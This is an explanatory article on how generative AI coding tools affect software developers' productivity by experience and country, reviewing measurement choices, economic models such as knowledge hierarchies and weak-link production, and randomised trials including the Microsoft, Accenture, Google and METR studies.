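# How Generative AI Changes Software Developers' Productivity, by Experience and by Country

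## What a productivity gap between developers is and how AI could change it

Generative AI, which produces new text or code on request, reached software development earlier than most other kinds of work. Developers, who write and maintain computer programs, differ a good deal in how much they produce. Senior developers usually produce more than junior ones, and output per developer also varies between countries. Economists call such a difference a productivity gap. AI coding tools could narrow the gap by raising the output of the least productive developers, or widen it if the most productive developers benefit most.

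The expectation that the gap would narrow came largely from studies outside programming. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 customer-support workers whose company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. It found that the assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average, by about 30% among the less skilled and less experienced, and hardly at all among the best. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals short writing tasks and found that access to ChatGPT cut the time they needed by 40% and raised the quality of their work by 18%, with the weakest writers improving most. Economists call it skill compression when a gap narrows because weaker or newer workers gain more. These results ran against the usual pattern, since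 earlier waves of computing had tended to favour skilled workers.

Early company trials of GitHub Copilot, a coding tool, suggested the same for programmers. But *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a *Science* study of 160,097 developers, found measurable gains only among experienced ones. The studies disagree partly because they differ in what they measure, whom they compare and how they compare them.

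### How software is made, and which steps count as output

Developers write code in plain text files, usually in an editor that flags errors as they work. They save each set of related changes as a commit, with a short description, and the team can undo it later if it causes trouble. Most teams share their work on a platform such as GitHub, which stores each project in a repository and lists its issues (bugs to fix and features to add). A developer who takes on an issue works on a separate branch of the code, so that unfinished work doesn't get in anyone's way. When the work is ready, the developer opens a pull request to ask colleagues to merge the changes into the main version. Someone reviews the code, may send it back, and eventually merges it. From time to time the team packages the project as a numbered release.

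Researchers measure output at nearly all of these steps. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, timed how long recruited developers took to write a small web server. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, include issues closed and pull requests merged among their measures. The *Science* study counts commits. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also use commits for their main results because commits are discrete, frequent and easy to track, though they acknowledge that there is no consensus measure of a developer's productivity.

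The estimated effect of AI depends heavily on which measure of productivity is used. For developers who took up Copilot in 2022, Demirer and colleagues estimate 228% more lines of code, 36% more commits and 10% more releases, so three studies of the same people could report very different effects and all be right. The choice of measure can also tilt a comparison between juniors and seniors. If AI lets a junior open twice as many pull requests and a senior spends the afternoon reviewing them, commit counts leave out the senior's reviewing and so show the junior catching up.

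The tools have changed too. Code completion came first. Copilot, which GitHub launched in June 2022, suggests the next lines as the developer types, and the developer accepts, edits or ignores them. From early 2025, coding agents began to take on whole tasks. Some read the project, edit several files, run the tests and try again while the developer watches and approves the changes. Others work alone on a remote computer, taking an issue from the developer and returning a pull request for review. GitHub introduced one of these in May 2025. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way, depending on the size of the task and how closely the developer supervises. Most published estimates of AI's effect on productivity concern code completion and chatbots. There is no strong reason to expect them to hold for agents, because completion speeds up typing and leaves every later step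 to people, while an agent that works alone leaves them mainly the review.

### Access, use and effect

Discussions of AI at work often confuse access, use and effect. Access means that a developer could use a tool, for example because their employer pays for it or the supplier serves their country. Use includes both adoption, which is whether the developer uses AI at all, and intensity, which is the share of their code that AI writes. The effect is the change in output that results from use.

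Having access to an AI tool can be very different from using it. Among the support workers with the AI assistant, the average worker followed only 38% of its suggestions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted the workers into fifths by how closely they followed the assistant in their first month, and productivity rose by 10% in the lowest fifth and by close to 25% in the highest. They add that some of this difference may reflect who chooses to follow the advice. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who is using AI to code?*, the early version of the *Science* study, that experiments usually count people as treated once they have access, which doesn't show how intensively they use the tool.

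For a group of developers, the pieces fit together in a simple approximation:

gain in output ≈ intensity of use × effect per unit of use

The effect per unit is the percentage by which output would rise if AI wrote all of the code. Daniotti and colleagues multiply this effect by the share of code that AI writes, using laboratory trials in which people with AI finished programming tasks 21% to 55% faster. If AI writes 30% of the code in ordinary work, the implied gain is 6.3% to 16.5%.

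A group can therefore use AI more and still fall behind. If AI writes 40% of juniors' code and raises their output on that code by 5%, their total output rises by 2%. If AI writes only 25% of seniors' code but raises their output on it by 20%, their total output rises by 5%. The *Science* study found a similar pattern. Newcomers used AI in 37% of their code and experienced developers in 27%, according to Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, but the newcomers showed no significant gain. The same can happen between countries. Developers in a country where AI is hard to get may gain as much from each AI-written function as Americans do and still fall behind because they use fewer of them.

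The formula is a first approximation. It treats the tenth AI-written function as helping as much as the first, which may not be true. The developers who use AI most may also be the ones it helps most. The effect can also be zero or negative, and if it is negative, heavier use lowers productivity more.

### Ratios and absolute gaps

Even with perfect measurements, "the gap narrowed" is ambiguous, because the gap can be a ratio or a difference. Suppose a junior developer completes 10 tasks a month and a senior completes 20. If AI raises the junior's output by 30% and the senior's by 20%, they complete 13 and 24. The ratio of the senior's output to the junior's falls from 2 to about 1.85, but the difference grows from 10 tasks a month to 11.

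The ratio falls whenever the junior's percentage gain exceeds the senior's. The absolute gap is harder to narrow because the senior's percentage applies to a bigger base. It shrinks only if the junior's percentage gain exceeds the senior's multiplied by the starting ratio, which here means a gain of more than 40%. A manager who wants to know how many juniors could do one senior's work needs the ratio, while someone who wants to know where the additional software comes from needs the absolute figures.

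Real data show the same split. Demirer and colleagues divide the developers who took up Copilot in 2022 into quarters by how active they had been beforehand. The least active quarter averaged 0.9 commits a week and gained 85%. The most active averaged 24.4 and gained 21%. Multiplied out, that is less than one additional commit a week at the bottom and about five at the top, so the ratio drops from roughly 27 to 18 while the absolute gap widens from about 23 commits to 28. The multiplication is rough, since the percentages are averages of each developer's own percentage change, and such averages can mislead when people start from very different levels. A footnote in the paper gives the example of one developer who goes from 1 commit to 2 and another who goes from 100 to 110. Their average gain is 55%, though together they produce only 11% more. (The footnote puts this last figure at 5%, apparently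 by dividing by the sum of their commits instead of the mean.)

In the customer-support study, the gap narrowed by both measures because the least skilled fifth of workers solved 36% more problems per hour and the most skilled fifth gained nothing.

### Who counts as experienced

How researchers separate junior from senior developers depends on their data. Company records give job level and years at the company, and surveys can ask about years of work. Daniotti and colleagues use how long somebody has been active on GitHub. Demirer and colleagues sort people by recent activity, which measures output, though readers can easily mistake it for experience. In a 2025 trial by the evaluation group METR, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, experience means familiarity with one particular project, averaging five years.

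These definitions can put the same person in opposite groups. A programmer with twenty years in banking who has just opened a first GitHub account is a senior by job level and a newcomer by time on the site. A senior developer with decades of experience who changes employers starts with no knowledge of the new company's code. The amount of time that counts as experienced also varies by job. Among the support workers, anyone with more than a year's service was in the most experienced group, while a software company might still consider a developer with one year a beginner.

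Brynjolfsson and colleagues are unusual in separating skill from experience. They measure skill by ranking workers on speed, problems solved and customer satisfaction over three months, and experience by months in the job, and each analysis holds the other factor constant. The gains were largest for the least skilled and the least experienced workers. Some of the worst performers in any month merely had a bad month and will recover with or without AI, which can look like skill compression when workers are sorted by past performance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this and found no strong sign of it, partly because output also rose among the top third of workers after the assistant arrived.

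### How researchers isolate the effect of a tool

The cleanest way to measure a tool's effect is to offer it to people at random, but some who get the offer never use the tool, and some who don't get the offer find it themselves. The intention-to-treat effect is the difference in average output between everyone who received the offer and everyone who did not, whether or not they used the tool. A company can use it to estimate what it would gain from buying licences. The effect on adopters, which economists call the local average treatment effect, is the effect on those who used the tool because of the offer. If the offer changes output only through use, this effect equals the intention-to-treat effect divided by the difference in use between the two groups.

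In Noy and Zhang's experiment, for example, 80% of the people who were told they could use ChatGPT did so, as did 10% to 20% of the control group, a difference of 60 to 70 percentage points. The offer saved 11 minutes on a task that took the control group 27. Dividing 11 by 0.7 or 0.6 gives a saving of 16 to 18 minutes for people who used ChatGPT because of the offer. This adjustment matters when researchers compare juniors with seniors, because if juniors accept the offer more often, their intention-to-treat effect will be larger even if the tool helps every user equally.

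Outside experiments, tools are usually not assigned at random, so the people who get one may differ from those who do not. Support workers with the AI assistant solved 2.5 problems an hour, and workers who never received it solved 1.7. But the first group was already solving 2.0 an hour before it got the assistant. Difference-in-differences accounts for this by subtracting the second group's improvement from the first group's over the same period. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, which may be false if, for instance, managers give the tool first to people who are already improving fast.

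Fixed effects apply the same idea to individuals by comparing each person only with themselves at other times. This removes the influence of anything that stays constant about the person, such as talent, schooling or work habits. For the support workers, the estimated gain is 24% with adjustments only for month and location. It falls to 15%, the study's headline figure, with fixed effects for each worker and adjustments for the experience they gain over time.

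Fixed effects cannot control for changes within a person over time. For example, a developer who starts an ambitious project may, because of that project, both turn to an AI tool and commit more code in the same week. Demirer and colleagues warn that developers tend to adopt new tools during busy periods, so they match each adopter with someone who was similarly active at the same point in the previous year.

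## Theory: why AI might help beginners more, or experts more

AI might help beginners more because it can supply knowledge they lack. A new developer can spend an afternoon on an error message that a colleague could explain in a minute. An AI tool that has learned from skilled people's work can give that explanation, but an expert who already knows it gains little. *Generative AI at Work* fits this account because the support workers it studied used an assistant that had learned from the conversations of successful colleagues. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written course materials, reports that in the studies that found narrowing gaps, the AI either supplied know-how that weaker users lacked or handled tasks on which its answers could be trusted.

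AI might help experts more because, even when it writes the code, someone still has to decide what the program should do, describe it precisely, and notice and fix mistakes, and people get better at all of these with practice. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a model by Agrawal and colleagues in which AI replaces the skill of carrying out an improvement but raises the value of "opportunity judgment", the ability to see where an improvement is possible. Jones (2026) likewise notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert.

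Whether AI helps beginners or experts more depends largely on who has to judge its output. According to *Verified, not generated*, users had to decide for themselves what to accept in the studies where AI widened gaps or did harm. Consultants who used AI on a task beyond its ability reached correct answers less often than consultants without it. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds that ambiguity matters more than difficulty. Gaps may shrink on structured tasks, but they often persist or widen when the task is ambiguous or calls for judgement. AI should therefore help beginners more on a programming exercise with automatic tests, and experts more on a vague feature request in a large old project.

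It is less clear that judgement will stay scarce. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, argue that AI differs from earlier software because it learns from examples and so can acquire tacit knowledge too. Experience may also combine a part that complements AI with a part that belongs to the old way of working. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) separates the two and shows that, under certain conditions, there is a single point in a career where the gains give way to obsolescence. If that is right, the benefit of AI could rise with experience and then fall, and a study that compares only "juniors" with "seniors" would miss that pattern.

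### Which part of the job AI takes over

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, treat a job as a bundle of tasks, ranked from 0 to 1 by the expertise they require. A worker must be able to do every task in the job that machines do not do, so the hardest remaining task determines who can enter. Automation begins with the easy tasks and moves up to harder ones.

Suppose one job requires expertise of up to 0.4, another requires up to 0.8, and machines can do any task that requires up to 0.3. A person with expertise of 0.35 qualifies for neither job. If automation advances to 0.45, machines do all of the first job's expert tasks and anyone can do the rest, so new people enter and the wage falls. The second job loses only its easier tasks. Its workers spend their time on the tasks between 0.45 and 0.8, so they produce more and earn more, and nobody new qualifies. If automation later passes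 0.8, anyone can do the second job too, and its wage also falls.

Autor and Thompson find this pattern in American data from 1980 to 2018. Computers took over the simpler bookkeeping of accounting clerks and left them the problem-solving. Their average real wage rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. For inventory clerks, computers took over the more expert work, such as computing prices, and left the counting and stocking. Their wage fell from $14.30 to $12.43, and their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because each clerk became so productive that employers needed fewer.

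Pay therefore doesn't always rise with productivity. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) give the example of an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks to automation. Output per worker rises whichever tasks are automated. But wages rise if those were the inexpert tasks, and stay flat or fall if they were the expert ones.

In software, the same task can be expert work in one job and routine in another. Writing code to somebody else's specification is the hardest thing many junior developers do, but for a senior developer it may be the routine part of a job that also includes design and review. Under the model, AI that writes code would therefore open junior work to more people and make senior skills more valuable. AI that designs systems well would open senior work to more people too.

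The model is less useful for explaining productivity gaps within a team, because it assumes that any two workers who qualify for a job produce the same amount in it. But it does show that comparing group averages can mislead when AI changes who is in the group. If AI lets people become programmers who could not have done so before, average output among juniors can fall even though AI has helped every one of them.

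### AI that advises and AI that acts

Luis Garicano's model of knowledge hierarchies, published in 2000, describes firms in which less knowledgeable people do the routine work and pass on the problems they cannot solve. Each person has a knowledge level z between 0 and 1, which is the share of problems he or she can solve alone. Answering a question takes a more knowledgeable colleague, the solver, a fraction h of the time that a worker spends on a problem. One solver can therefore support this many workers:

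n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

If z and h are both 0.5, workers get stuck on half of their problems and one solver can support four workers. If the solver can handle 90% of problems, the team completes 3.6 problems in the time the five people would take to complete 2.9 working separately.

Ide and Talamàs add two forms of AI to this model. Advice-only AI can answer questions but cannot take on a problem itself; their example is GitHub Copilot. Autonomous AI can do anything that a person with the same knowledge can do, including the routine work. The table shows the wages that follow from their formulas, using the settings from their worked example, in which people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and h is 0.5. A wage of 1 equals the value of one solved problem.

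| Worker | AI's knowledge | No AI | Advice-only AI | Autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least knowledgeable (z = 0) | 0.425 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Most knowledgeable (z = 1) | 0.425 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 2.00 |
| Least knowledgeable (z = 0) | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Most knowledgeable (z = 1) | 0.85 | 1.58 | 1.24 | 2.00 |

Advice-only AI helps the least skilled workers because it solves problems for them without competing for their work. In the model, it is also free because computing power is abundant and has no other use, so these workers keep the whole gain. But it competes with the most skilled workers, who also give advice.

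Autonomous AI lets the most knowledgeable person supervise many agents. With AI knowledge of 0.85, one expert can support about 13 agents. Each agent rents for 0.85, which is what it could produce alone, and produces 1 with the expert's help, so the expert earns 13.3 × 0.15, or about 2. The least knowledgeable person has to compete with these agents. Weak agents do that person the most harm, because they take over routine work and draw the best human solvers away without being good enough to replace their advice. Total output is still higher with autonomous AI than with AI that only gives advice.

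The result depends on several assumptions. The model assumes there is always more work than people and machines can do, so everyone stays employed. In an extension where computing power outruns the available work, everyone less knowledgeable than the AI becomes unemployed. If the AI can solve every problem, the most knowledgeable people lose as well. The model also assumes that a solver either knows the solution or does not, so nobody passes on a plausible wrong answer. Programmers are used to seeing such answers, and that is when beginners most need the judgement they lack.

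Ide and Talamàs argue that becoming a problem-solver takes more knowledge in countries where people are more knowledgeable or communicate more easily. The same autonomous AI might therefore match only routine workers in a rich country but match problem-solvers in a poorer one. It would then push people towards problem-solving in the rich country and towards routine work in the poorer one, where it would also give the least knowledgeable people a cheap source of help.

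### The step that AI does not speed up

A developer who writes code ten times faster does not review it ten times faster. Economists call the slow steps in a process weak links. Demirer and colleagues model each step as a combination of what the previous step delivers and the effort that people add, using a production function with constant elasticity of substitution. For code and review, it looks like this:

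output = [α × code^ρ + (1 − α) × review^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight α, between 0 and 1, reflects how much output depends on the code. The elasticity σ measures how easily code and review can replace each other. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, so plenty of code can make up for little review. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and each is of limited use without the other.

Suppose that α is 0.5 and that a developer starts with one unit of code and one of review, which gives one unit of output. AI multiplies the code by A while review stays the same, so output becomes [0.5 × A^ρ + 0.5]^(1/ρ). If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5. Ten times as much code then multiplies output by 4.3, and output has no upper limit as A grows. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1. Twice as much code then raises output by 33%, ten times as much raises it by 82%, and an unlimited amount could only double it.

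Output is capped because ρ is negative when σ is below one, so the code term's A^ρ shrinks towards zero as A grows. Output therefore approaches (1 − α)^(σ/(σ − 1)), which is finite. A lower elasticity means a lower cap. At the elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimate, unlimited code would raise output by only 26% in this example.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. Even with infinite output of some tasks, total output stays finite, and the very large gains arrive only when machines take over the last weak links. According to slides from Stanford (2026), software is about 2% of GDP, so an infinite amount of it would make the United States only about 2% richer.

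Assuming that review time stays fixed overstates how much review limits the gains from faster coding. If every piece of code needs a set amount of review, faster coding adds nothing under that assumption. But a developer who used to split the day evenly between coding and reviewing could spend the whole day reviewing if coding took no time, and so double their output. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* allows for this shift in a similar model, where people move time away from coding when the two kinds of work are complements.

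A tool's effect on the final product also depends on where it enters the development process. The gain from code completion has to pass through every step after the code is written. An agent that delivers a finished pull request skips several of those steps, and a smaller improvement at that point can add more to the final product than a large one at the start.

The theory so far doesn't distinguish juniors from seniors. Demirer and colleagues include how much AI output a person can check in an hour, but they treat it as a property of the tool. Suppose instead that it varies between people. A junior writes 50 lines an hour and can properly check 100, while a senior writes 100 and can check 300. Without AI, the senior produces twice as much as the junior. With an agent that writes more than either can check, the senior produces three times as much. If the senior could check only 150 lines,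 the ratio would fall to 1.5. The agent therefore widens the gap if seniors' advantage in checking is larger than their advantage in writing, and narrows it if smaller.

### What the theories predict, and what would count against them

Code completion should help juniors more than seniors because it is close to advice-only AI, supplies knowledge that beginners lack, and leaves the developer in charge of each line. Trials would count against this prediction if seniors who used completion as much as juniors gained a larger percentage on comparable tasks. The *Science* study points that way because it found no gain among newcomers, unless they gained something that commits do not record, such as time.

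People who review and delegate well should gain more from agents. Experience ought to help with both, though a senior who has never delegated may do worse than a junior who is good at it. A fair test has to measure code that passed review and kept working, because anyone can produce many commits with an agent. The prediction would be wrong if agents increased juniors' output of working software as much as seniors', or if skill at reviewing made no difference to the gain.

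Better agents could weaken either advantage. Seniors' skill at checking code matters less as agents' code needs less checking, and under the hierarchy model experts also lose their advantage once agents know more than the best developers. The change may be uneven, since *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that improvements in AI quality raise productivity non-linearly when AI carries out several neighbouring steps in a row. If the expert advantage held steady or grew through several generations of stronger agents, that would be evidence against the prediction that better agents weaken it.

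The weak-link model predicts that gains shrink at each step towards the finished product, whatever the developer's experience. The results for Copilot's early users fit this prediction, as their lines of code rose far more than their releases. A tool that sped up only the writing of code but raised releases as much as lines of code would refute the model.

The hierarchy model implies that the same autonomous AI should help the least knowledgeable developers more in countries where expertise is scarce, provided they have access to it. The model would be hard to defend if developers with equal access and use gained no more from the AI in poorer countries than in rich ones.

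## Randomised experiments

In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly choose which developers get an AI tool, or which tasks a developer may use one for, so a difference in output too large to be due to chance can be attributed to the tool. Most trials with professional developers have tested code completion, which in theory should help juniors more than seniors.

### Set tasks against the clock

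In May and June 2022, just before Copilot became generally available, Peng and colleagues recruited 95 freelance programmers on the website Upwork and asked them to write a small web server in JavaScript. They gave 45 of them, picked at random, access to Copilot and a one-minute video about it. The other 50 could use anything else, including web search. They timed each person until the program passed twelve automatic tests, and paid more for faster work.

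Programmers who finished with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes taken by those who finished without it. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, is 21% to 89%. The averages exclude ten people in the Copilot group and fifteen in the other group who did not complete the study. If some of the fifteen were slow programmers who would have finished with Copilot, the comparison understates the time saved.

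Less experienced programmers seemed to save more time. Peng and colleagues estimate that each additional year of programming experience cut the saving by about eight minutes, with a p-value of 0.063. This means that if experience made no difference, there would be about a 6% chance of finding an effect at least that large. Researchers usually look for a p-value below 0.05. The estimate also assumes that every year of experience matters equally. It implies that a programmer with ten years more experience than average would have saved almost no time, but a sample of 70 people is weak evidence for that.

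In a trial at Google in the summer of 2024, Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 of the company's engineers a harder task (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). The engineers had to build a logging service inside Google's own systems, starting from ten files of code they had not seen before. Half used three AI features, including code completion and a tool that writes code from a plain-language request, and the other half worked with these features switched off. Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, and those without it took 114. After adjustment for seniority and working habits, the best estimate is that AI cut the time by 21%, but the confidence interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more.

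The Google trial defined seniority by job level, from early career to just below executive. Paradis and colleagues predicted that senior engineers would gain more, reasoning that no one who writes code at Google is a true novice. The estimate was in that direction, but with a p-value of 0.706, it could easily be due to chance. The trial also excluded anyone with less than a year at the company.

In both trials, the people who spent most of their day coding appeared to gain most, though only Peng and colleagues found a significant difference. Neither task let participants use long experience with a particular project, which is a large part of a senior developer's advantage over a junior one at work. The trials therefore compare general programming skill and provide little evidence about senior developers working on familiar code.

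### Three companies try Copilot on their own staff

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses three experiments that companies ran during ordinary work to help them decide how widely to adopt Copilot. The companies were Microsoft, which owns Copilot and employs two of the paper's six authors; the consulting firm Accenture; and an unnamed electronics manufacturer that is one of the hundred largest American companies.

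Microsoft's experiment began in September 2022 with 1,746 developers, mostly in the United States. The company emailed about half of them an offer of Copilot, but only 8.5% of those signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminders in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%, but by April so many developers in the control group were asking for Copilot that Microsoft gave them access. The two groups therefore differed substantially in their use of Copilot for only a short time.

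Accenture's trial ran from July to December 2023 with 320 developers. It offered training and asked managers to encourage use, and more than 60% of the treated group adopted Copilot within a couple of months. The manufacturer gave access to all 3,054 of its developers but invited teams in random order over about six weeks, so teams with and without access could be compared only until the last teams were invited. After Cui and colleagues removed people who had changed jobs, left or adopted early, 4,867 developers remained.

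Their main measure is the number of pull requests a developer completes per week. They estimate Copilot's effect on the developers who adopted it, and give more weight to weeks in which the two groups differed more in their use of it, because the effect is hard to measure when everybody has the tool.

The estimated gain in pull requests was 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer. Only the Microsoft figure is statistically significant by itself. Cui and colleagues average the three, weighting more precise estimates more heavily, and find a 26.08% increase, with a standard error of 10.3 points and a confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. Microsoft receives about 64% of the weight and the manufacturer only 6%, although the manufacturer supplied more than 60% of the developers.

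The size of the gain depends on choices in the analysis. If every week is given equal weight, the estimate falls to 19% and is no longer statistically significant. Accenture had abandoned an earlier trial after it laid off 42% of the participants. The data from that trial are poor and suggest a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error almost as large. Including those data lowers the overall gain to 21%.

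The intention-to-treat effect is much smaller. Over the 29 weeks before Microsoft's control group began to use Copilot, developers who were offered it completed only 3.9% more pull requests than the control group, while the estimated effect on adopters was 22%. The ratio of these figures implies that the share of developers using Copilot averaged only about 18 percentage points higher in the treated group. Neither estimate is statistically significant.

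More pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful work, because developers can split the same job into smaller pieces or submit worse code. Cui and colleagues found no sign of worse code at Microsoft. The share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10%, and code that developers compiled was about as likely to work as before.

### Juniors and seniors at Microsoft

Only Microsoft supplied data on experience. Cui and colleagues divided its developers in three ways: by job level, by whether they had been at the company for more or less than the median time, and by how many pull requests they had completed before the trial. Microsoft kept the exact median tenure confidential, but it lies between two and four years. Tenure counts only time at Microsoft, so a developer with "short tenure" might have spent fifteen years at other companies.

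The table shows the estimated change in pull requests. The preferred and unweighted estimates are both effects on adopters, but the preferred one gives more weight to the informative weeks.

| Developers | Preferred estimate | Unweighted estimate | Intention-to-treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior level | +40% | +26% | +13% |
| Senior level | +7% | −20% | −8% |
| *p-value of the difference* | 0.13 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
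| Shorter tenure | +39% | +31% | +15% |
| Longer tenure | +13% | −18% | −5% |
| *p-value of the difference* | 0.21 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Less productive before | +33% | +29% | +11% |
| More productive before | +24% | −14% | −3% |
| *p-value of the difference* | 0.65 | below 0.01 | 0.01 |

The estimated effect of Copilot is larger for juniors in every comparison, but in the preferred estimates the difference is not statistically significant. The intention-to-treat differences are significant, but they reflect both the effect of using Copilot and how many developers took it up. By the end of the data, 81.6% of developers with shorter tenure had tried it, compared with 72.1% of those with longer tenure. The gap by job level was smaller, at 79.2% for juniors and 74.4% for seniors. Developers with shorter tenure were also more likely to keep using Copilot after the first month. Because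 the study counts anyone who has tried Copilot as a user from then on, seniors who stopped using it lower the estimated effect for seniors.

Differences in uptake can shrink a gain but not turn it into a loss, so the negative figures for seniors need another explanation. Copilot may really have led them to produce fewer pull requests, perhaps because they had to review more code from juniors on the same team. The figures may also be an artefact of the calculation. Cui and colleagues use a single regression in which the effect of Copilot can differ between groups. If the adjustment for each week is the same for juniors and seniors, the regression's estimates of Copilot's effect can include ordinary career changes.

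Suppose Copilot has no effect, there are equal numbers of juniors and seniors, and over the same months juniors' output grows by 10% as they learn the job while seniors' falls by 10% as they move into management. The average developer's output does not change, so the regression's baseline is no change for anyone. Juniors with Copilot would appear to gain 10% from it and seniors to lose 10%. The unweighted and intention-to-treat columns show roughly this pattern. The split by earlier output may also partly reflect developers recovering from a slow few months.

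The random draw was also slightly uneven, with juniors making up 61% of the treated group and 55% of the control group (p = 0.03). Fixed effects do not remove differences in how fast people improve. If juniors' output grew 10 points faster than seniors' for reasons unrelated to Copilot, the imbalance would add about 0.6 points to the intention-to-treat effect and three or four points to the effect on adopters in the same weeks. A smaller problem is that the researchers could observe job levels only from March 2023, six months into the trial, so a junior promoted during those months would count as a senior.

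The trials' preferred estimates for seniors are positive, at 7% by level and 13% by tenure, but they are too imprecise to rule out no gain, a small loss, or a gain as large as the juniors'. Later papers often report that seniors gained nothing. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), for example, summarises the trials as finding "little or no measurable speed-up" among seniors who knew their codebase. The trials did not time anyone, and they recorded how long people had worked at Microsoft, not how well they knew the code.

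Cui and colleagues also split the developers into quarters by earlier output. The least productive quarter gained 15%, the next 53%, the third 31% and the most productive 18%, so gains did not fall steadily as earlier output rose. By tenure, the newest quarter gained 59% and the longest-serving quarter lost 5%, which is closer to a pattern in which the weakest gain most, though these estimates are even noisier than the others.

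Even if the preferred estimates are exactly right, they do not show that the absolute gap in weekly pull requests narrowed. Developers in the less productive half gained 33% and those in the more productive half gained 24%, so the gap shrinks only if the more productive half had been completing less than about 1.4 times as many pull requests as the other half. The ratio was almost certainly higher, because the researchers formed the halves by counting pull requests.

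### Accenture's offices in Southeast Asia

Accenture ran its trial in several Southeast Asian offices, making it the only company trial from outside the rich countries, although the region includes Singapore, which is rich. Developers there changed clients' live systems, and their work went through several rounds of checks. Before the trial, each completed about 0.13 pull requests a week, against 0.86 at Microsoft. The estimated gain of 18% (standard error 19 percentage points) therefore amounts to about one more pull request a year for each developer who used Copilot.

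Among the other measures, commits fell by 4%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Builds, in which a developer compiles the code to see whether it works, rose by 92%. The share of builds that succeeded fell by 17%, or around nine percentage points from a starting share of about half. Developers may have accepted Copilot's suggestions and compiled the program to test them. That could be a sensible way to work if compiling is quick, but it could also mean that they checked the code less carefully. Cui and colleagues found only weak evidence that they checked less carefully.

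The differences between Accenture and Microsoft cannot be attributed to country, because Accenture's developers did a different kind of work, probably in a wider range of programming languages. They also received training and felt some pressure from managers to use the tool.

Most programmers in the Upwork trial also lived in poorer countries (India and Pakistan), and the median participant earned between $10,000 and $19,000 a year. The trial found a much larger time saving than the Google trial, but on an easier task. Programmers who earned less than $20,000 saved almost exactly as much time as the rest. However, the standard error was 27 minutes, so the trial could have detected only a very large difference. None of these experiments gave the same task and tool to enough developers in both rich and poor countries to compare them.

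### Experienced developers on projects they know

For METR's trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited sixteen experienced developers to work on large public software projects to which they already contributed regularly. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and each developer had made about 1,500 commits to theirs over five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

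Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as bugs to fix, and broke up anything likely to take more than two hours. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and agent. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden.

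This design avoids two weaknesses of the company trials. The developers defined each task before the coin flip, so splitting work into smaller pieces when using AI could not raise the task count. Each developer worked both with and without AI, so differences in talent among the sixteen mattered less.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The difference in simple averages was larger, at 34%, but the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder, according to the developers' own forecasts. The 19% estimate adjusts for that difference in difficulty.

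Screen recordings show that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers, reviewing the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three-quarters said they read every line the AI wrote, and more than half often had to make major changes. They also spent time on attempts that they threw away. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before deleting the result and starting again by hand.

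Familiarity seems to explain part of the slowdown. Before each task was randomised, developers rated how often they had done that type of task and whether they would need to look anything up. AI slowed them down more on tasks they already knew well and could do from memory. Their comments about AI were much more positive for unfamiliar work. One developer who had never used Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change, estimated that AI saved three hours. The ratings cover only the second half of the tasks, so Becker and colleagues call this moderate evidence.

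This result fits the theory that AI helps by supplying knowledge a person lacks, but here the important factor is familiarity with the task rather than length of career. All sixteen developers were experienced, usually with more than ten years of work, yet the same person could gain from AI on one task and lose on the next. If that holds generally, a senior developer who joins a new company may gain as much from AI in the first months as a junior does. The trial included no juniors, so it cannot show whether they would have gained on the same projects. Becker and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to small new projects, unfamiliar code or later AI.

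### How well developers judge their own speed

Before METR's trial, the participating developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%, but AI had increased it by 19%. Outside experts overestimated the time saved even more, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%, even though both groups knew the trial's design.

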